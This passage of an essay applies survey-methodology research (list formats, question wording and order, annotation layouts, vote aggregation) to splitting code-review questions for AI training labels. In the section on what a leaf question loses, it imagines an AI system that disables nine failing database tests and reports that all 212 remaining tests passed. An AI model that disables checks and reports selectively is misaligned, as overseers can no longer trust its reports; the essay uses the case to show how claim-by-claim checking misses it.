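In the example, two parts would give a total of 44 and three would give 54, both much closer to 48 than the single answer or the monthly ones. Belli and colleagues remark that a lucky researcher may occasionally get the degree of splitting "just right". But the right number of parts is T/m, which depends on the T the researcher is trying to find out.

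The model covers only people who estimate. It does not explain Menon's finding that splitting the question reduced overreporting, because people who recall and count separate occasions do not need to rely on an average.

### Ticking a list or answering every item

Most leaf questions ask for a yes or no instead of a count. The company could have its reviewers tick all the faults that apply from a list, or it could require a yes or no for each fault, which survey researchers call forced choice. Survey designers used to treat the two formats as interchangeable, using tick lists on paper and forced choice on the telephone.

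Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, compared the two formats 16 times in surveys of students at Washington State University. On average, students said yes to 5.0 options per forced-choice question and ticked 4.1 in the check-all lists. The difference was significant in 15 comparisons and nearly significant in the other. The size of the difference depended heavily on the subject. Of 13 possessions, students ticked 6.4 and said yes to 6.7. Of 12 phrases that might describe the campus, they ticked 4.4 and said yes to 6.6.

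The extra yeses could come from closer attention, because forced choice makes people consider every item, while someone with a list can tick the first few that fit and move on. In that case, forced choice gives better ground truth. The extra yeses could also come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what is asked, in which case the list gives better ground truth.

Smyth and colleagues favour attention as the explanation for the difference between formats. In the web surveys, students spent about two and a half times as long on forced-choice questions as on check-all lists, which seems too large a gap for the extra clicks alone to explain. Students who got through the lists faster than average significantly preferred options near the top on eight of ten questions. Slower students ticked 5.6 options on average and faster ones 3.7, but this is weaker evidence than it seems,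 because ticking more boxes takes more time.

They also tested for acquiescence by adding "neutral" or "don't know" to two of the forced-choice questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, some of them should have chosen the new option and the share of yeses should have fallen, but it didn't fall on either question. This rules out acquiescence by undecided students, but not by students who say yes to everything without thinking, because they would not pick "neutral" either.

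*When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) reports a larger experiment by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which asked 4,581 adults about twelve unpleasant events, such as losing a home to foreclosure. Forced choice produced more yeses on every item, by 8 percentage points on average. Lau and Kennedy had no records to check, but they presumed the higher figures were more accurate, reasoning that people are more likely to hide a misfortune than to invent one. They also tried to discourage automatic agreement by spelling out the answers, as in "Yes, has happened to me".

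The presumption is reasonable for drug treatment or bankruptcy. It is less reasonable for being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman, the item with the largest gap, which 36% ticked and 52% said yes to. People have little reason to be ashamed of being overcharged, and many might decide on reflection that a bill had been rather high.

The polling company YouGov asked Americans which of twelve drinks they had ever tried, including water, which everyone has drunk. When asked about each drink separately, 99% said they had tried water, compared with 93% of those who were given a list. Among adults under 30 who were given a list, 16% left water unticked, so they must have been skipping items. The water item can detect inattention but not acquiescence, because a person who agrees with everything also answers it correctly. A test for acquiescence would need a drink that doesn't exist.

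The two explanations do predict different patterns. Let p be the true share of people to whom an item applies. If a fraction m of them overlook it in a list, the list gives p(1 − m), and the loss is greatest for common things. If a fraction a of the people to whom it does not apply say yes anyway, forced choice gives

p + a(1 − p),

and the excess is greatest for rare things. In another YouGov experiment, the share of people who had ever owned a smartphone was 90% with separate questions and 75% with a list, and the higher figure was closer to census data. For vegetarians the figures were 6% and 5%. If even one person in twenty had been agreeing with everything, the share of vegetarians should have come out near 10%. The margin of error was about three points, so a little acquiescence could have gone unnoticed, but overlooked items explain these results much better.

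That conclusion holds for facts about people's lives but is less secure for vague statements. Pew had earlier asked people which of several traits described them well. When "honor and duty are my core values" appeared in a list, 44% ticked it, while 78% said yes when asked about it on its own. Lau and Kennedy do not know why the gap was so large. Few people would deny having honour when asked directly, so acquiescence is a plausible part of the explanation.

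The question "Does this change add a database query?" resembles the smartphone question, so forced choice should make reviewers less likely to miss something. "Is this code easy to maintain?" is closer to the items about honour and duty. A reviewer who tends to agree will approve bad code if yes is the favourable answer and reject good code if yes means a fault.

The format matters less if the company only wants to know which faults are most common. In Pew's experiment on unpleasant events, the order of the items from most to least common was almost the same in both formats.

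### Direction first, then strength

Splitting questions has worked better with attitude scales. A seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" makes people decide which side they are on and how strongly in a single step. A branching question asks for the side first and then the strength. Krosnick and Berent (1993) found that branching questions with a label on every answer measured political attitudes more reliably than single scales with labels only at the ends; people's answers were more consistent from one interview to the next. Both the branching and the labels seemed to contribute.

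Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) used several national surveys to find the best way to split a rating question into direction and strength. They recommend first offering three directions, such as like, dislike and neither, then asking people who take a side to choose among three levels of strength. People who choose a clearly labelled middle option should not get a follow-up question about which way they lean. This produces a seven-point scale, which performed better than scales with three, five or nine points.

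Branching avoids the problem with the phone calls because the second question refines the first answer, leaving no small parts to overestimate and add up. Consistent answers suggest less random error, but they can still be wrong. Attitudes have no billing records to check them against, so researchers judge accuracy indirectly, for instance by how well the answers predict other things the same people say. Unlike an attitude, a reviewer's verdict that a code change is safe can turn out to be false, however firmly the reviewer holds it.

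### Long and short lists of food

Economists measure poverty in many countries by asking households what they consumed, using questionnaires that range from fewer than 20 items to more than 400. Longer lists had produced higher totals in El Salvador, Indonesia, Jamaica and Ecuador, but those comparisons did not show which totals were right. Beegle, De Weerdt and colleagues (2011), in *Methods of Household Consumption Measurement through Surveys*, randomly assigned eight questionnaires to about 4,000 households in Tanzania. No records existed of what the households ate, so the best available benchmark was a two-week diary kept by every adult in some of the households. Trained staff visited these households frequently to check the entries.

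Three of the questionnaires asked about food over the previous seven days and differed only in how they listed the foods. One listed 58 foods. Another listed only the 17 most important, and the researchers scaled up the total to allow for the rest. The third grouped all 58 foods into 11 broad categories, such as "vegetables".

The list of 58 came closest to the diaries. The list of 17 recorded about 6% less food than the long list, and the 11 categories recorded almost 32% less in the main analysis, though in a simple comparison of averages the long list was 21% above the categories. Leaving out the minor foods therefore lowered the recorded amount much less than merging them did. The scaling worked because an earlier survey had shown that the 17 foods made up 77% of food spending. With the categories, people had to think of the individual vegetables themselves. The long list took 49 minutes,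 only seven or eight more than the shorter ones.

The same researchers later found that this apparent success for splitting relied on two errors that roughly cancelled. *Decomposing Response Errors in Food Consumption Measurement* (Friedman, Beegle and colleagues, 2016) looks separately at whether a household reported eating a food and how much it said the food was worth. Households left out foods even with the long lists. In the diaries, 67% of households consumed tubers such as cassava, compared with 58% or 59% with the long lists and 52% to 54% with the shorter ones. But when households did report a food in the seven-day list of 58, they usually put its value too high. Friedman and colleagues warn that the two errors may not cancel elsewhere.

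They are unsure why the values were too high. People may have included food from before the seven days, an error called telescoping, or used a rule of thumb based on a large purchase. The tendency to overestimate small categories could also explain it. The total was nearly right even though many of the answers that went into it were wrong. That may be good enough for an economist who wants average consumption, but not for a company that trains an AI system on each leaf answer separately, because the system would learn the individual errors, which cancel only in the total.

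People in rural, poorer and less educated households were more likely to leave several important kinds of food out of their survey answers, so the survey made these households look poorer than they were.

Asking for a typical rate was no better. One questionnaire, which took 76 minutes, asked what households consumed in a "usual" month. People reported eating more kinds of food than the diaries showed, but reported too low a value for nearly all of them. Food in rural Tanzania varies with the season, so few households have a usual month to report.

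The experiment also tested splitting the question by person, so that each adult reported only what they knew. Diaries kept by one member for the whole household recorded 13% to 20% less consumption than diaries kept by every adult. The largest gaps were in fruit, drinks and meals outside the home, where the recorded value was more than a third lower. People often consume these out of sight of whoever keeps the household diary, so a longer list of foods would not have helped that person report them.

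## Wording, question order and missing context

The Tanzanian households forgot some foods and overvalued many of those they remembered. Survey researchers separate such mistakes by dividing the process of answering a question into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, forming a judgment from it, and turning that judgment into a response. Forgetting a food is a failure of retrieval, while overvaluing it is usually a failure of judgment. Researchers developed this scheme in the 1980s. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski based a book on it in 2000, and Rosenfeld Media's *Survey book of the month, February 2011* (2011) explains their version for people who design forms.

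### What splitting changes at each step

Understanding a question includes working out its logical form, linking its key terms to concepts and identifying what information the questioner wants. Splitting a broad question into narrower ones makes most of this easier. Reviewers asked "Is this code change safe to merge?" have to decide what counts as safe. They have much less to decide when asked "Would the automated tests catch a mistake in the new lines?" But a reviewer who sees only the narrower question has fewer clues about why the company is asking.

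A narrow question supplies cues at the retrieval step. These cues can help people notice something they would otherwise overlook, but the phone-call study showed that they can also make people overestimate. For a code reviewer, retrieval mostly means opening files. A narrow question directs the reviewer to certain files and may make them less likely to open others.

Splitting the root question affects the judgment step most. Someone who answers the root question directly has to weigh everything they found, including whether one fault makes another worse. With leaf questions, each reviewer judges one piece, and the company combines the answers using a rule that someone wrote before seeing the change. This makes the reviewers' task easier, but it leaves the weighing, which is the hardest part, to the rule.

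In the response step, people fit their judgment to the available options. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the tests would catch a mistake will probably answer "yes", which leaves the remaining doubt unrecorded. This happens once with a holistic yes/no question and five times with five leaf questions.

Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, concludes that the four-step model still leads to useful research but neglects people's motivation and the social side of answering. One of two approaches that fill these gaps is satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of working carefully through every step. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Annotation Sensitivity* that some people go further and give incorrect answers to shorten a survey. A tired reviewer therefore has a reason not to report a problem if each reported problem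 opens another page of questions.

The other approach treats a questionnaire as a conversation, in which people use the earlier questions to work out what the questioner wants to know now.

### Same meaning, different answers

In the strict sense, framing means that people give different answers to logically equivalent wordings. If the wordings differ in meaning, different answers may both be right. CBS News asked a random half of a sample whether "the result of the war" in Iraq was worth the costs, and asked the other half whether "removing Saddam Hussein from power" was worth them. According to Frankovic in *Forbid Or Allow?*, more people said yes to the second version early in the war. This difference isn't framing, because a person can consistently value Hussein's removal and regret everything else about the war.

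In the classic test of equivalent wordings, published by Donald Rugg in 1941, half of a sample of Americans were asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Not allowing something and forbidding it amount to the same thing, but 75% would not allow the speeches and only 54% would forbid them. Schuman and Presser ran further experiments with the two verbs in the 1970s, and others have tested them in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Frankovic gives figures for two American questions from 1989 that can be compared with Rugg's.

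| Topic | Would forbid it | Would not allow it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (published 1941) | 54% | 75% | 21 points |
| Marriages between black and white people (1989) | 19% | 32% | 13 points |
| A speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 34% | 35% | 1 point |

In New Zealand in the same year, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches that promote racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. The gap between the two wordings therefore varies widely by topic, and Frankovic describes double-digit gaps as the exception. A company can't measure the gap on one question and subtract it from the answers to another.

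People answer differently when asked whether something should be forbidden than when asked whether it should be allowed. The experiments behind *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* indicate that people hold similar attitudes whichever verb they read, but translate those attitudes differently into yes and no. Someone with mild reservations, for example, may say no to forbidding a thing and also no to allowing it. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) notes that researchers commonly attribute the gap instead to the verbs' extreme connotations.

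A reviewer with mild reservations about a code change could do the same. Suppose 40% of reviewers say yes to "Should the company block this change?" With a gap as large as Rugg's, 61% would say no to "Should the company allow this change?" A majority vote would merge the change under the first wording and reject it under the second. Adding reviewers would make each result more certain without resolving the contradiction.

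Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which wording affected questions about opinions more than questions about facts, so "Does the change add a database query?" is probably less sensitive to wording than any question with "should" in it. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, attribute one wording effect to cultural values, so a wording that makes no difference to one group of reviewers may still affect another.

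### How one question affects the next answer

A company may want the same reviewer to answer the leaf questions first and then give an overall verdict. Answering a specific question can shift the answer to a general one that follows it, in either direction.

Surveys about happiness have produced both contrast and assimilation effects. In one that Schuman and Presser reported, 52.4% of married Americans called themselves "very happy" with life in general when that question came first. When a question about their marriage came before it, only 38.1% did, although most of them called their marriage very happy. The general answer moved away from the specific one, which is a contrast effect. Turner (1984) found that people rated their lives higher after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances. There, the general answer seemed to move towards the specific one, which is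 an assimilation effect.

To find out when each effect occurs, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, gave questionnaires to students at the University of Illinois. The general question was how happy they were with life. The specific question was how happy they were with their dating or, in a second experiment, how many dates they went on in a month. Each experiment had 180 participants and three versions of the questionnaire. In one version, the general question came first. In the other two, the specific question came first, but in only one of these were the two introduced together, as questions about two areas of life that matter for well-being.

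The researchers measured the correlation between the two answers. A correlation of 0 means that a straight line fitted to the answers doesn't help predict one from the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts perfectly.

| Version of the questionnaire | Correlation with happiness with dating | Correlation with number of dates |
|---|---|---|
| General question first | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Specific question first | 0.55 | 0.66 |
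| Specific question first, with a joint introduction | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Judging by the squared correlations, happiness with dating accounted for about 3% of the variation in general happiness when the questions were asked in one order and 30% in the other. The average ratings did not change significantly, so anyone who looked only at averages would have missed the effect.

Strack and colleagues attribute the high correlations to retrieval. Students who have just thought about dating still have it in mind when they judge their lives. Introducing the two questions together changes how students understand the second one. If somebody asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", the listener takes "family" to mean the children, because the wife has already come up. After a question about work, "family" includes the wife. Similarly, students who saw the questions as a pair seem to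 have read "life in general" as "life apart from dating".

In a third experiment, with only 40 students in Mannheim, participants reported how happy they were and how satisfied they were with their lives. The answers correlated at 0.91 without an introduction, but at 0.59 when an introduction presented happiness and satisfaction as two aspects of well-being. Two leaf questions that mean nearly the same thing may therefore get more different answers when they appear as a pair, because people look for a reason the questioner asked both.

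The prediction changes when several specific questions come before the general one. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1990), in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, argue that people then always take the general question as a request to sum up, and their experiment supported this. A reviewer who answers five leaf questions and then "Is this change safe to merge?" will probably give a verdict that summarises the five answers. If the new page writes passwords into a log file and none of the five questions covers that, the final question may do little to reveal it.

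These results are more than thirty years old, and larger studies have found weaker effects. Lucas (2018) reports in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* that Schimmack and Oishi (2005) ran several studies of question order and failed to reproduce the large differences. Their meta-analysis of the available experiments found that most showed only small differences. They argued that asking about a topic first should have little effect if it is already on people's minds all the time, like health or romance, or if hardly anyone thinks it matters to their happiness, like local buses.

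The original experiments were also small, with 60 students per version. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.66, and from about −0.36 to 0.14 for the correlation of −0.12. Order clearly mattered among these students, but the size of the effect is uncertain, as is whether other people would show it.

At least one large study did find a sizeable order effect. Deaton (2012) found in Gallup polling data that people reported lower satisfaction with their lives after questions about politics. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, add that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's ratings only if they disapproved of that direction. A single question that turned people's attention back to their own lives removed the effect Deaton had found. Lucas concludes that the mental processes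 behind order effects probably exist but usually have little influence on ratings of well-being.

This may offer little reassurance to a company that uses code reviewers, because Schimmack and Oishi's argument depends on people having thought about their own lives for years. A reviewer who opens an unfamiliar code change has no settled view of it, and the previous question may well determine what comes to mind. Companies would be wise to expect larger order effects in code review until somebody measures them. A company that checks the answers to its leaf questions against the same reviewers' overall verdicts should get the verdicts first, because otherwise the agreement may come from the order of the questions.

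### One screen or two

The evidence closest to AI training comes from annotators who label social media posts. They often have to decide whether a post contains hate speech and whether it contains offensive language, which are two leaf questions about the same text.

Beck and colleagues (2022), whose results Kern and colleagues summarise, varied how they presented the two questions to annotators. With both on one screen, annotators found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. On separate screens with hate speech first, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4%. With offensive language first, they were 39.3% and 33.8%. Only the hate speech figures fit Kern and colleagues' description of the pattern as reversing with the order. Annotators found offensive language slightly less often when they labelled it first.

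Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment to test whether such differences affect AI systems trained on the labels. They call this annotation sensitivity. They randomly assigned 917 Americans to five layouts, and each person labelled up to 50 tweets. All 3,000 tweets got three sets of labels in every layout, apart from a few corrupted ones.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
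| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The experiment cannot show whether this was because the questions were not split or because only that screen used a tick list, and people say yes less often on tick lists than when they answer every item. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, however, splitting the questions across two screens lowered the share of tweets labeled offensive. These results do not show which way splitting will move an answer.

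Across the experiments, annotators found more hate speech when they looked for it first. Perhaps someone who has just called a tweet offensive takes the hate speech question to ask for something worse, much as "family" comes to mean the children. Annotators who go through all the tweets twice may also get tired. Kern and colleagues suspect that fatigue lowered the quality of the second round, in which people who had already checked every tweet for hate speech found less offensive language than those who started with offensive language.

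These results don't show which layout gives the most accurate labels. Kern and colleagues note that the truth about hate speech is hard to define, and they don't treat even the tweets' original labels as correct. They compared each tweet's most common label across layouts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between layouts was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of the disagreement would have occurred even if the layouts had been identical, because different people labelled the tweets in each one. The amount is unknown because no layout had a second group of annotators for comparison.

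Training models on the labels helps to separate random error from systematic error. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that researchers often use to classify text, separately on the labels from each layout. On offensive language, the models trained on the four split layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, much more than the labels had. Training had apparently averaged out much of the random error. But these models agreed with the model trained on the tick list at only 0.68 to 0.75, barely more than the labels themselves had. The models learned the difference between the tick list and the other layouts because it was systematic.

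The differences in accuracy were modest. Kern and colleagues tested every model on labels from all five layouts combined, and averaged its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets. For offensive language, the model trained on the tick list scored 77.2%, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on those from other layouts, so a mismatch with the test labels probably doesn't fully explain the tick-list model's lower score. For hate speech, all five models scored between 68.1% and 70.4%.

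In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, the newest study of these tweets, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human labels and had seven language models label the same tweets under twelve designs. The share of tweets that people labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across layouts, and the share they labelled hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. According to Reiter and colleagues, this makes the estimated shares 13 to 15 times as variable as random sampling of tweets alone would. Design affected the language models' labels more, with standard deviations of 4.6 and 5.1 points across the designs most like the human ones.

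When a language model repeated the same task, its labels had a median agreement of 0.91, but agreement with its earlier labels fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Consistent answers therefore do not show that the questions are well designed. Likewise, giving human reviewers the same form twice does not show how they would have answered a different one.

Reiter and colleagues also found that when both questions were put together, the share of tweets called offensive fell by 6.0 percentage points among people but rose by 2.7 points among language models. They warn that experiments on people cannot predict how a particular model will respond. The warning is sensible, but the two tests differed. People ticked items on a list, while the models had to give a label for each question, which could explain some of the contrast. Either way, a company shouldn't choose a form for its reviewers by testing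 it on a language model.

### What a leaf question loses

Separating a question or statement from its context can hide what its words refer to, what conditions apply to it, and why the question was asked.

A leaf question can omit context needed to judge a claim. Without the previous sentence, a reader can't tell whether "it" in "It removes special characters before saving the text" means the old filter or the new one. Similarly, "The filter stops every known attack when strict mode is on" becomes false, or at least unproven, if whoever prepares the question drops the last five words. This second error is harder to catch because readers can notice an unexplained "it", but nothing in the shortened sentence shows that a condition is missing.

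The loss of purpose is harder to spot because the question still makes sense. Strack and colleagues give the example of "Where were you born?" In a survey, "in Chicago" is a useful answer and "in a hospital" is not, but in another situation the hospital could be what the questioner wants to know. A reviewer asked whether a code change is "small" faces the same difficulty. A two-line change to how the shop checks passwords is small if the company wants to schedule the review, but not if it wants to know the risk.

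A statement can also keep its referents and conditions and still mislead. Suppose an AI system writes this about its own work on the login page:

"The new page passed all 212 automated tests. Nine other tests, which send customer text to the database, kept failing, so I switched them off."

The company splits the report into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements extracted from a longer text, and sends each to a different reviewer. One reviewer gets "The new page passed all 212 automated tests", counts 212 passes in the test log and correctly marks the claim as true. Another correctly confirms that somebody switched off nine tests. The first claim alone suggests that the page works, but together the two claims mean that the page passed every test except the ones that matter most for the database question. A rule that counts true claims gives the report a perfect score, even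 though anyone who read both sentences together would have refused to merge the change.

The reviewers missed the problem because no leaf question covered the relation between the claims. Both answered correctly, so more careful reviewers would not have helped. Asking "Did the system switch off any test that covers the changed code?" would have revealed the problem, but somebody has to see the two sentences together to think of asking it.

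Giving reviewers the whole report can also bias their answers. The surrounding text changes how people read a question, as the happiness experiments showed, and a persuasive paragraph can influence the answer to a narrow factual question that follows it. Showing reviewers each question without the report removes some of this influence, but also information they need.

### Two questions in one

Splitting is clearly right for a double-barrelled question, which asks about two things but accepts only one answer. If the question is "Is the new code fast and secure?", a reviewer who finds the code secure but slow should strictly answer no, but some will say yes because security matters more to them.

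Suppose that, of 100 reviewers, 40 think the code is both fast and secure, 30 think it is only secure, 20 think it is only fast, and 10 think it is neither. If a single question asks about both qualities, anywhere from 40 to 90 reviewers could say yes, depending on how the 50 with mixed views respond. Two separate questions remove this ambiguity, with 70 reviewers saying the code is secure and 60 saying it is fast. The company should keep each person's two answers together, because from the totals alone it could tell only that between 30 and 60 reviewers think the code is both.

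The original labelling task for the tweets had a similar problem. It treated hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive, so an annotator who saw both in a tweet could report only one. Kern and colleagues thought this too restrictive and let annotators choose both when they relabelled the tweets.

A question can contain "and" without being double-barrelled. "Do the new filter and the new login form work together?" asks about one thing, the connection between them. If it were split into "Does the filter work?" and "Does the form work?", a judge could correctly answer yes to both even if the form's text bypasses the filter.

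## How errors in the answers combine

People will get some leaf questions wrong even when the list is complete and the wording is clear. How much those mistakes affect the root answer depends on how the company combines the answers. Suppose the online shop has extended its list to ten conditions and merges a code change only if reviewers confirm all ten. Reviewers are right about each condition 95% of the time, and a mistake on one condition makes a mistake on another no more likely. For a change that meets every condition, the chance that they confirm all ten is

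0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The company would therefore block 40% of its safe changes, even though its reviewers rarely misjudge any single condition. A change with exactly one fault passes only if reviewers miss that fault and judge the other nine conditions correctly, which happens about 3% of the time.

A company that only wants to keep faults out of its shop could accept these verdicts, but they make poor ground truth. If 90% of changes are safe and the rest have one fault each, fewer than 1% of the approved changes are unsafe, but nearly 80% of the blocked ones are safe. An AI system trained on these verdicts would learn what "unsafe" means mostly from false alarms.

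If three reviewers answer each question and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right about each condition 99.3% of the time, and the chance of confirming all ten conditions rises from 60% to 93%. However, if a misconception misleads every reviewer on 2% of leaf questions, and each reviewer is still right 95% of the time overall, three reviewers per question confirm all ten conditions only 79% of the time, and adding more reviewers cannot raise this above 82%. If reviewers share all their errors, the figure stays at 60%.

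Errors can also be correlated across questions, for instance because a reviewer holds a false belief that bears on several of them. This is an advantage for safe changes. If a reviewer who gets one condition wrong gets all ten wrong, the company blocks only 5% of its safe changes. But correlation also makes reviewers more likely to miss both faults in a change that has two. They miss both once in 400 times if their errors are independent and once in 20 times if their errors always coincide, in which case the second check adds no protection.

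### When one favourable answer is enough

Some root questions need only one favourable answer. Suppose the shop keeps ten backups of the old version and can undo a change if at least one works. Reviewers again judge each backup correctly 95% of the time.

If none of the backups works, there is a 40% chance that reviewers pass at least one of them by mistake. If exactly one works, there is only about a 3% chance that the company wrongly concludes that none does. These percentages are the same as before, but now the more common mistake is the dangerous one. To bring the 40% down to 5%, reviewers would have to be right about each backup 99.5% of the time. The same error rate can be a nuisance under one rule and unacceptable under another, so how accurate leaf answers must be depends on the rule.

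### Random error in combined estimates

When the answers are numbers, errors in the same direction compound, so that two overestimates of 20% multiply to one of 44%. Logarithms make the general pattern easier to see, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. If each of k parts has an error with standard deviation s on the logarithmic scale, and any two of these errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the product's error is

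k × s² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

When four parts are multiplied together and their errors are independent, the product's typical error is twice that of a part. Splitting the question then reduces random error only if people's errors on the parts are less than half as large as their errors on the whole. If the errors on the parts have a correlation of 0.5, they must be less than about a third as large.

The question about Argentine immigrants failed this test, because people's answers varied as much on each part as on the whole. If the errors were independent, four or five such parts would be needed to produce the spread of the combined answers, and MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the errors were not independent. For the world's wheat crop, splitting the question narrowed the range of the middle half of the answers from more than a factor of 1,000 to less than a factor of 10.

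For probabilities, Ravinder and colleagues used a model from psychological measurement to express the random error of a combined estimate in terms of its components, and compared it with the error of a direct judgment. The simplest case has a single condition C. Let a be the probability of the outcome if C holds, b its probability if C does not hold, and c the probability of C. Suppose people judge a, b and c with small random errors of the same variance as their error when they judge the outcome directly. Suppose also that their errors on a and b have correlation ρ, while their error on c is independent of both. The usual rules for adding variances then imply that the combined estimate has less random error than the direct one if, approximately,

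(a − b)² < 2c(1 − c)(1 − ρ).

The left side is small when C makes little difference to the outcome. The right side is largest when the probability of C is about 50% and the errors on a and b are independent.

For example, if heavy traffic (C) has a probability of 40%, and a login page has a 50% chance of failing in its first week with heavy traffic and a 20% chance otherwise, the combined probability of failure is 32%. With independent errors, the left side of the condition is 0.09 and the right side is 0.48, so splitting the question helps. If each judgment is typically off by 10 percentage points, the combined estimate is typically off by about 8.

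Now suppose traffic almost determines whether the page fails, with a failure probability of 95% in heavy traffic and 5% otherwise. The combined estimate is then off by nearly 12 points. Asking about the traffic is almost the same as asking about the failure, so the two extra judgments mostly add noise.

If the errors on a and b are perfectly correlated, the right side is zero and splitting cannot help. Splitting also does not remove bias. If reviewers put both conditional probabilities 10 points too high, their combined answer will also be 10 points too high. The students in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* gave more accurate answers when the question was split into parts, but much of that gain probably came from reducing random error, which a company could also do by asking more people.

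Multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of likely steps makes random error larger. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95%, and people's estimates of each are typically off by 5 points, with independent errors, the product is typically off by about 10 points.

According to a calculation in *Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* (1992), splitting an additive score into more attributes usually reduces its variance, but by less with each further split. In the paper's experiment, people rated six imaginary jobs twice, two weeks apart, at four levels of detail, from one overall score to twelve specific attributes. With more attributes, the scores from the two sessions differed less. The correlations between the sessions did not change significantly, however, so people may have been no more consistent about which job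 was better. One possible reason is that averaging many ratings pulls every job's score towards the middle of the scale, which brings the two sessions' scores closer together without making the ranking more stable. A company choosing between two versions of a login page needs a stable ranking more than stable scores.

### Voting on the parts or on the whole

A company with several reviewers can combine their answers in two ways. It can take the majority answer to each leaf question and derive a verdict from those majorities, or it can have each reviewer reach a verdict and take the majority of the verdicts. Suppose a change is safe to merge only if it meets two conditions, and three reviewers answer as follows.

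| | Does customer text pass a check? | Can the team restore the old version in time? | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company merges the change if it combines the majorities on the two conditions, but not if it counts the reviewers' verdicts. The results differ even though none of the reviewers has made a mistake in logic. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars have discussed the same problem in jury votes.

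Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, ask which voting procedure is more likely to find the truth. In their example, members of a university department vote on whether a colleague deserves a permanent post, which requires two premises to be true, that the colleague is good enough at teaching and that the colleague is good enough at research. They assume that each premise is true with probability q and that there is an odd number of voters, each of whom is right about each premise with probability p. They also assume that the premises are independent of each other and that the voters' judgments are independent.

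If both premises are true, a single voter reaches the right verdict only by being right about both, which happens with probability p². Voting on the premises does better in this case because the majority on each premise corrects many individual mistakes before the answers are combined. If at least one premise is false, the right verdict is no, and a voter can reach it by mistake. For example, someone who thinks a candidate is weak at teaching and strong at research, when the reverse is true, will still correctly vote no. This happens more often with single voters than with majorities because single voters make more mistakes, which gives voting on the conclusion an advantage.

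Putting p = 0.7 into their formulas gives the following chances of a correct result.

| Chance that each premise is true | 3 voters, premises | 3 voters, conclusion | 11 voters, premises | 11 voters, conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.1% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| 90% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% |

Voting on the premises is usually better, but voting on the conclusion tends to be better when there are few voters, when they are not very competent and when the premises are seldom true. The longer version, *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006), adds that voting on the premises is always better if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons. A company that trains an AI system on the leaf answers has that aim, because each leaf answer becomes a label. If two wrong leaf answers happen to produce a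 correct verdict, the company still trains on two wrong labels.

In the bottom row, eight extra voters hardly improve the vote on the conclusion. Because p² is 0.49, each voter is slightly more likely than not to wrongly say no when both premises are true, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong in those cases. With two premises, this happens whenever voters are right about each less than 71% of the time. With ten, the threshold is 93%. If reviewers are right about each of ten conditions 90% of the time, a very large panel will block almost every safe change if it votes on the conclusion, but approve almost every one if it votes on each condition.

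The shop's three reviewers are right 95% of the time, which is just above the threshold. If they vote on each condition, 93% of safe changes get through, compared with 65% if they vote on the conclusion. For changes with exactly one fault, voting on the conclusion is slightly better because it lets through 0.3% of them instead of 0.7%.

These comparisons assume that panel members make errors independently. If the whole panel shares a misconception about a condition, voting on that condition will only confirm the misconception. Voting on the parts also makes strategic voting easier, as Bovens and Rabinowicz point out. A reviewer who wants to block a change but expects to lose the vote can answer no on a condition that the change meets.

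The result can also depend on how far the company splits the question. Suppose customer text is safe if either the login form or the database software cleans it. One reviewer believes that only the form cleans the text, another that only the database software does, and a third that neither does. If the company asks whether at least one of the two cleans the text, the panel says yes by two to one. If it asks about the form and the database software separately, the panel says no to each by two to one, and the company concludes that the text is unsafe. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an example with this structure and leave open how serious the instability is. It seems fairly serious for anyone designing leaf questions, since one more round of splitting can reverse the answer even when no reviewer has changed their mind.

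### Experts and formulas

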